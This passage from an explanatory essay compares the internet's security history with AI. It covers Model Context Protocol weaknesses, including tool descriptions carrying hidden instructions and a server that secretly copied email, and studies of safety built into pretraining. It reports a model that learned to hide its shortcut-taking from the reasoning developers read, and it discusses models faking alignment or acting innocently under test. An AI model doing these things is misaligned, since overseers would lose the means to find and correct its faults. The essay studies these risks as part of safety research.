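None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase was in the time needed to fix planning errors, which rose from 8 minutes at the first review to 24 minutes when developers tested individual pieces of code.

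The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people working for 61 days. All of them used a management process meant to catch errors early, which came from the employer of two of the authors. The data also stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues accept that the rule may still hold for very large systems and for a basic architecture that much else depends on. They mention engineers at Toshiba and IBM who said that fixing errors after delivery on large projects costs more than 100 times as much as fixing them early, although nobody can check the data behind those ratios.

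Defenders of the internet lesson can point to the size of the study's projects, but they have a stronger reply. The study timed only repairs made before delivery, so it could not show how hard it is to fix a design that machines and programs already use and that must keep working when it changes. A team that finds its own mistake before delivery only has to correct the code. Repairs to the internet were slow because thousands of independent organisations had to make them, often with little to gain from going first. The study therefore undermines the general claim that delay makes repairs harder, but not the narrower claim that late repairs are hard when many independent parties have to change together. In AI, the narrower claim applies more to the protocols that connect systems than to a model that one company runs.

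### The protocol that connects agents to tools

An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by searching files or sending email. To do this, it must exchange data with other programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives these exchanges a common format. A small program called a server offers one or more tools, and any agent that follows MCP can use them. Without a shared protocol, 10 agents and 100 tools could need up to 1,000 adapters. With one, they need only 110, one for each agent and tool. As more agents and tools adopt MCP, it becomes more useful to both toolmakers and people with agents.

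This network effect makes the protocol harder to leave than any particular model. Clark doubts that AI will become a "tippy" market, in which one product wins because everybody has to be where everybody else is, since one person can use Claude and another Gemini. But their agents still need a common way to reach the same tools. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, adopted MCP in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Some of those servers may be unused, but the count suggests that the period in which MCP is easy to change may be far shorter than it was for TCP/IP.

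MCP has already had to retain an old weakness. In March 2025 it added an optional, standard way to control access to restricted servers. This relied on a method for registering an agent's software with a server that was new to it, and many server developers lacked the expertise to set the method up correctly. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, tested remote servers that control access and found registration flaws in 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws would have let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access. The percentage excludes servers with no access control, so it is not a failure rate for MCP as a whole.

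In November 2025 the specification moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing programs would still work. The correction took only eight months. But as with HTTPS, publishing a better method is easier than getting everyone to adopt it, and some programs will probably keep using the old one as long as the fallback remains.

In April 2026, OX Security reported another weakness, in MCP's official development kits. The kits start a tool on the user's own computer by running whatever command is in the user's settings, without checking it, so someone who can alter the settings can run a harmful program. One proposed remedy was to start only verified tools. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol relies on the settings being trustworthy. It said that developers of applications that use MCP must provide the safeguards.

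Anthropic has a point, since an attacker who can alter a program's settings has often broken into the computer already. But TCP's designers could have said something similar about sequence numbers, which programmers relied on for security anyway. Everyone who builds on MCP's official kits inherits the unchecked command, and some will not realise that they must protect it. The proposed remedy would have stopped every existing server of this type from starting until its author published the necessary description and the makers of agent software enforced the new rule. Every additional server makes that change harder, so the case for acting early is stronger here than for almost anything else in AI.

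Other problems would remain even with a perfect protocol. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark behaved properly through 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outsider. Proof of the server's identity would not have protected people who already trusted it. Agents can also follow harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description, much as people fall for phishing. Bucknall and colleagues note that human gullibility changes little over time, but developers update models every few months, and those updates can remove old weaknesses or introduce new ones. Nobody has a reliable defence against hidden instructions, so MCP's designers could not have built one in at the start and can at most make it easy to add one later.

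Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit exist in MCP, but they do not claim to have established that it already has one. They recommend measures like those that spread HTTPS: free tools that scan and certify servers, warnings when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and certification requirements from large customers.

MCP also has the advantage, which BGP lacked, of being run by a few people. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final word on the protocol, and eight companies hold most of the power in the foundation to which Anthropic donated it in December 2025. The paper raises the concern that ordinary users and contributors cannot remove these leaders, but accepts that concentrated control might make it easier to put security first. Even so, the maintainers can change only the specification and the official kits, and have no way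 to make the developers of tens of thousands of servers install the new version.

### The case against early requirements

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that the internet flourished because nobody imposed requirements early. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. The Clinton administration took a similar view in its 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, writing that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Despite his regrets, Clark says "without apology" that the internet's benefits have outweighed the bad parts.

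The history of early government intervention supports this view. American export rules treated encryption as military technology, which made the internet harder to secure. Governments in the United States and Europe also required the use of OSI, the rival to TCP/IP, but let those mandates fade after OSI lost. If they had enforced them, path dependence would have locked in the mistakes of the committees that designed OSI. AI rules can also become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power may need very frequent updates, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. MCP spread without requiring access control, and a stricter protocol might have lost to it.

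Yet one early requirement clearly worked. The ARPANET's managers forced the switch to TCP/IP in 1983 by permanently disabling the old protocol. They could do this because the network was small and run by one authority. Nobody could order such a switch today, as the slow spread of IPv6 shows. The freedom that helped the internet grow was mainly freedom from needing the network operators' permission. Requiring MCP servers to check who is connecting would leave that freedom intact, because anyone could still write a server. The internet's success is a better argument against requiring a government licence for every new AI model, which would restrict that freedom much more.

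Dealing with harms as they appear also works only if people can recover from the first ones. Users could clean up after the ILOVEYOU worm, though it was expensive. Bommasani and colleagues think that powerful AI could cause some irreversible harms, although experts disagree about how likely these are. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rules written after a catastrophe can only prevent another one. They point to Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people after the company took shortcuts to keep up with competitors. The internet has never caused a catastrophe that society could not recover from, so its history is little help in judging how long it would be safe to wait with AI.

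## Does safety built into an AI model early hold better than safety added later?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. Each prediction error leads to small changes in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding better answers. Most safety training happens at this stage. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. Customers also fine-tune models to suit their own work.

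*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding safety later repeats the internet's mistake. It compares safety fine-tuning with efforts to secure BGP, because both add protection to a design that left it out. A model can receive far more kinds of input than its safety examples cover, so gaps remain. The paper shows models refusing a harmful request in one form and answering it in another. One simple trick for getting around these refusals worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes one explanation, which is that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it.

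These examples are good evidence that late safety training sometimes fails, but not that early training would fail less, because all the models received their safety training late. Testing that requires comparing similar models that differ in when the safety measures began.

### Harmless retraining as a test

Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early attempt to build safety in during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They attached human preference scores to the pretraining text of small models, with about 100 million parameters, and these models produced less toxic text than fine-tuned ones.

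In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data for a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness and rewrote the moderately harmful ones to explain the dangers. They turned the worst pages into moral lessons and into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also put warning tags in harmful passages so that the model could later avoid text likely to produce a tag. They then gave this model and an ordinary one nearly the same post-training, including safety examples, and both refused almost every harmful request.

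The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned both models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 8.4%. A test before the mathematics training would have rated them about equally safe. The researchers also varied the pretraining text:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with after mathematics training |
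|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and steering | 8.4% |

Deleting all harmful material from the training data, the most obvious early measure, made the model less safe. The researchers say this happened because a model trained without such material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

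### The cost in ability

Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard tests of ability. But when Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested the published model in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, it averaged 27% on four tests, against 48% for an ordinary model of the same size and design. On one test with four options per question, it scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

That comparison probably overstates how much the safety measures reduce performance. The ordinary model, Hugging Face's SmolLM2, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, whereas Maini and colleagues used a corpus of about 600 billion. Much of the gap may come from the smaller amount of training.

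Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and changed only when the safety measures began. Average scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that had the measures from the start scored highest. However, the models that got the measures later all learned from only safe text first, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have scored if they had started with ordinary web text.

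### How early is early enough?

Sam and colleagues also found that starting safety measures at the very beginning of pretraining was not always best. When the models generated text in the usual way, those whose measures began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were generally the safest. After mathematics training, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning was best only with the steering method that relies on warning tags. The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn some language and general knowledge before it can benefit from safety lessons, but they did not test this explanation.

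In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how a model itself behaves rather than whether it will help criminals. Each question offered two actions, one that the developers would want and one that involved, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. A model with 6.9 billion parameters chose the bad action 45% of the time. A second version, for which about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AI systems behaving well, chose it 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first version chose it 34% of the time and the second 9%.

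Most of this gain did not require an early start. After post-training, models that had the documents throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had them only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The documents lowered average ability by two to four percentage points. However, the test only required choosing between two options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. These models were too weak to attempt long tasks.

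*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and post-training in which models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to reason about harmful requests and ordinary problems in the same format. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 25–34% to 5–8%, and most of this improvement remained after later training with no safety examples. General ability also rose, though probably in part because the new stage gave the models practice at answering questions, which the original models had not had.

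Shang and colleagues tried a true retrofit, using the small safety-pretrained model as a teacher for ordinary "student" models that had already finished pretraining. Each student wrote answers, and the teacher's predictions corrected it token by token. After mathematics training, a student of the same size as the teacher complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for a model that had only the usual safety post-training. The student's average ability score stayed at 48%. The safety gain was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter student from another model family, which complied with 11.9% instead of 16.7%.

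So Neumann's rule that you can't add security to something not designed for it is too strong for language models. But the retrofit needed a teacher model trained for safety early, and the student was less robust than that teacher. When a fifth or more of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the student was no safer than a model with ordinary post-training, while the teacher remained much safer.

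In another case, the earlier measure had no advantage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested ways to stop a model from learning bad behaviour when its later training contains risky advice. A measure used in the stage before post-training cut the rate of bad answers from 49% to 21%. A similar measure used during post-training worked better on questions close to the training examples and about as well on others.

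### When later training contradicts the early lesson

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters and got the most discouraging results. They invented a job in which a model chooses which trading ship to send on a voyage. It could follow a charter of rules or pick the cheapest ship. The experiment had three main steps:

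1. After pretraining, the largest model learned from 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.
2. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same ship.
3. In tests where they pointed to different ships, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

When the researchers then replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the cheaper ship over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

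This result is consistent with the more hopeful experiments, because their later training was mostly unrelated to the early safety lessons, whereas these 164 examples directly opposed them. Early safety seems to hold better against unrelated later training than against training that contradicts it. Later training can also weaken a bad early lesson, which makes late repair easier. A model that had first learned to maximise profit chose the cheapest ship 92% of the time, but only 46% after a similar amount of training on charter examples. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than those tested in the study.

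### Knowledge a model never acquired

Early measures have worked best for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of all documents. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

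The researchers then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps (parameter updates) of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Attackers could typically undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. But filtering does not help if someone supplies the dangerous information along with the question, and no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. The tests used multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology, so they did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

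Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues but backfired for Maini and colleagues, probably because the two groups were trying to prevent different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove. A general willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anything.

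A model can infer dangerous knowledge that was removed from its training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented facts about drugs. They removed every direct answer to the question of which drug would cause a given injury, but kept ordinary descriptions of side effects. A small model worked out the dangerous answers from these descriptions, and gave them 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing the side effects as well brought this close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Adding short safety judgements throughout the training text worked better, with dangerous answers 2% of the time and 75% accuracy on safe questions.

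Real subjects pose the same problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. It also raises the question of whether larger models, which learn more from less text, will need much stricter filters.

### A penalty that hid the problem

Some measures do harm that developers can easily mistake for success. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means getting a good grade without doing the task properly.

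In a training run that Google describes, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts reduced those the model discussed openly by 61%. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned to leave mentions of shortcuts out of its reasoning more often, which removed evidence that the developers needed. Google cites this run as a reason it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is one company's account of one run, but it shows that building a safeguard into training can make a fault harder to find and repair.

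### Can the developer take the model back?

A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user at once and offer different versions to different people. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a model with dangerous knowledge filtered out and reserving the full one for trusted users.

A company gives up this control when it publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which O'Brien and colleagues quote, warns that there is then "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The same is true of the internet's installed base. But a new model does not have to work with old ones, so old copies don't delay a safer design as IPv4 delayed IPv6. The danger is that someone who wants to do harm can keep an old copy and retrain it.

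Early measures are therefore most useful in models whose weights the developer plans to publish, though they only make misuse harder. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

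Hosting a model is less of an advantage if the model resists correction. Williams-King and colleagues point to malicious software that behaves innocently when it detects a test machine, and warn that a capable model could do the same. Tice and colleagues discuss a model that recognises it is in training and pretends to agree with its developers to keep other goals. Good habits from pretraining might make such goals less likely to form, but the researchers leave this question for future work.

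If a capable system hid its goals, its developer might not know that it needed repair, and might have far less time to repair it than the 25 years HTTPS took to spread. This is the most serious reason to act early, but it has the least direct evidence. None of the experiments above tested a model that could resist correction in this way, and the internet's history doesn't provide that evidence either, because protocols don't try to avoid repair.

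### Jet engines

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a post on X in May 2024 that people cannot design safety for a technology they do not yet understand. He compared urgent calls to work out how to control AI smarter than humans to demanding in 1925 that transoceanic passenger jets be made safe, which nobody could have done before the turbojet was invented. Jets later became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering, he argued, without any special recipe for safety.

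The experiments on pretraining partly support LeCun. Deleting harmful text from the training data made Maini and colleagues' model less safe, even though the step sounds sensible and a law might well have required it. They could discover this only because they had a working language model to test. But LeCun's objection is limited by the fact that language models now exist. Researchers who compare ways to train them are working on the technology itself, even if future systems turn out to be very different.

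The comparison also depends on surviving the early failures. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, the authorities grounded the fleet and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. Nobody can withdraw an AI model from use in this way once its weights are public. LeCun's argument is a good reason to test a safety method before committing to it, but not a good reason to delay the testing.

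### A six-week delay

Until pretraining starts, a developer can still change everything the model will learn from. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

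Six weeks is long enough for many small experiments. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so 1,000 of them could finish a run in less than a day. But six weeks is probably too short to find out whether a promising result holds in the largest models after full post-training.

The delay will do little to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its decision does not bind its competitors. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be wrong, but even if the true figure were several times larger, the delay's benefit would depend mainly on what Anthropic changes before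 training begins.
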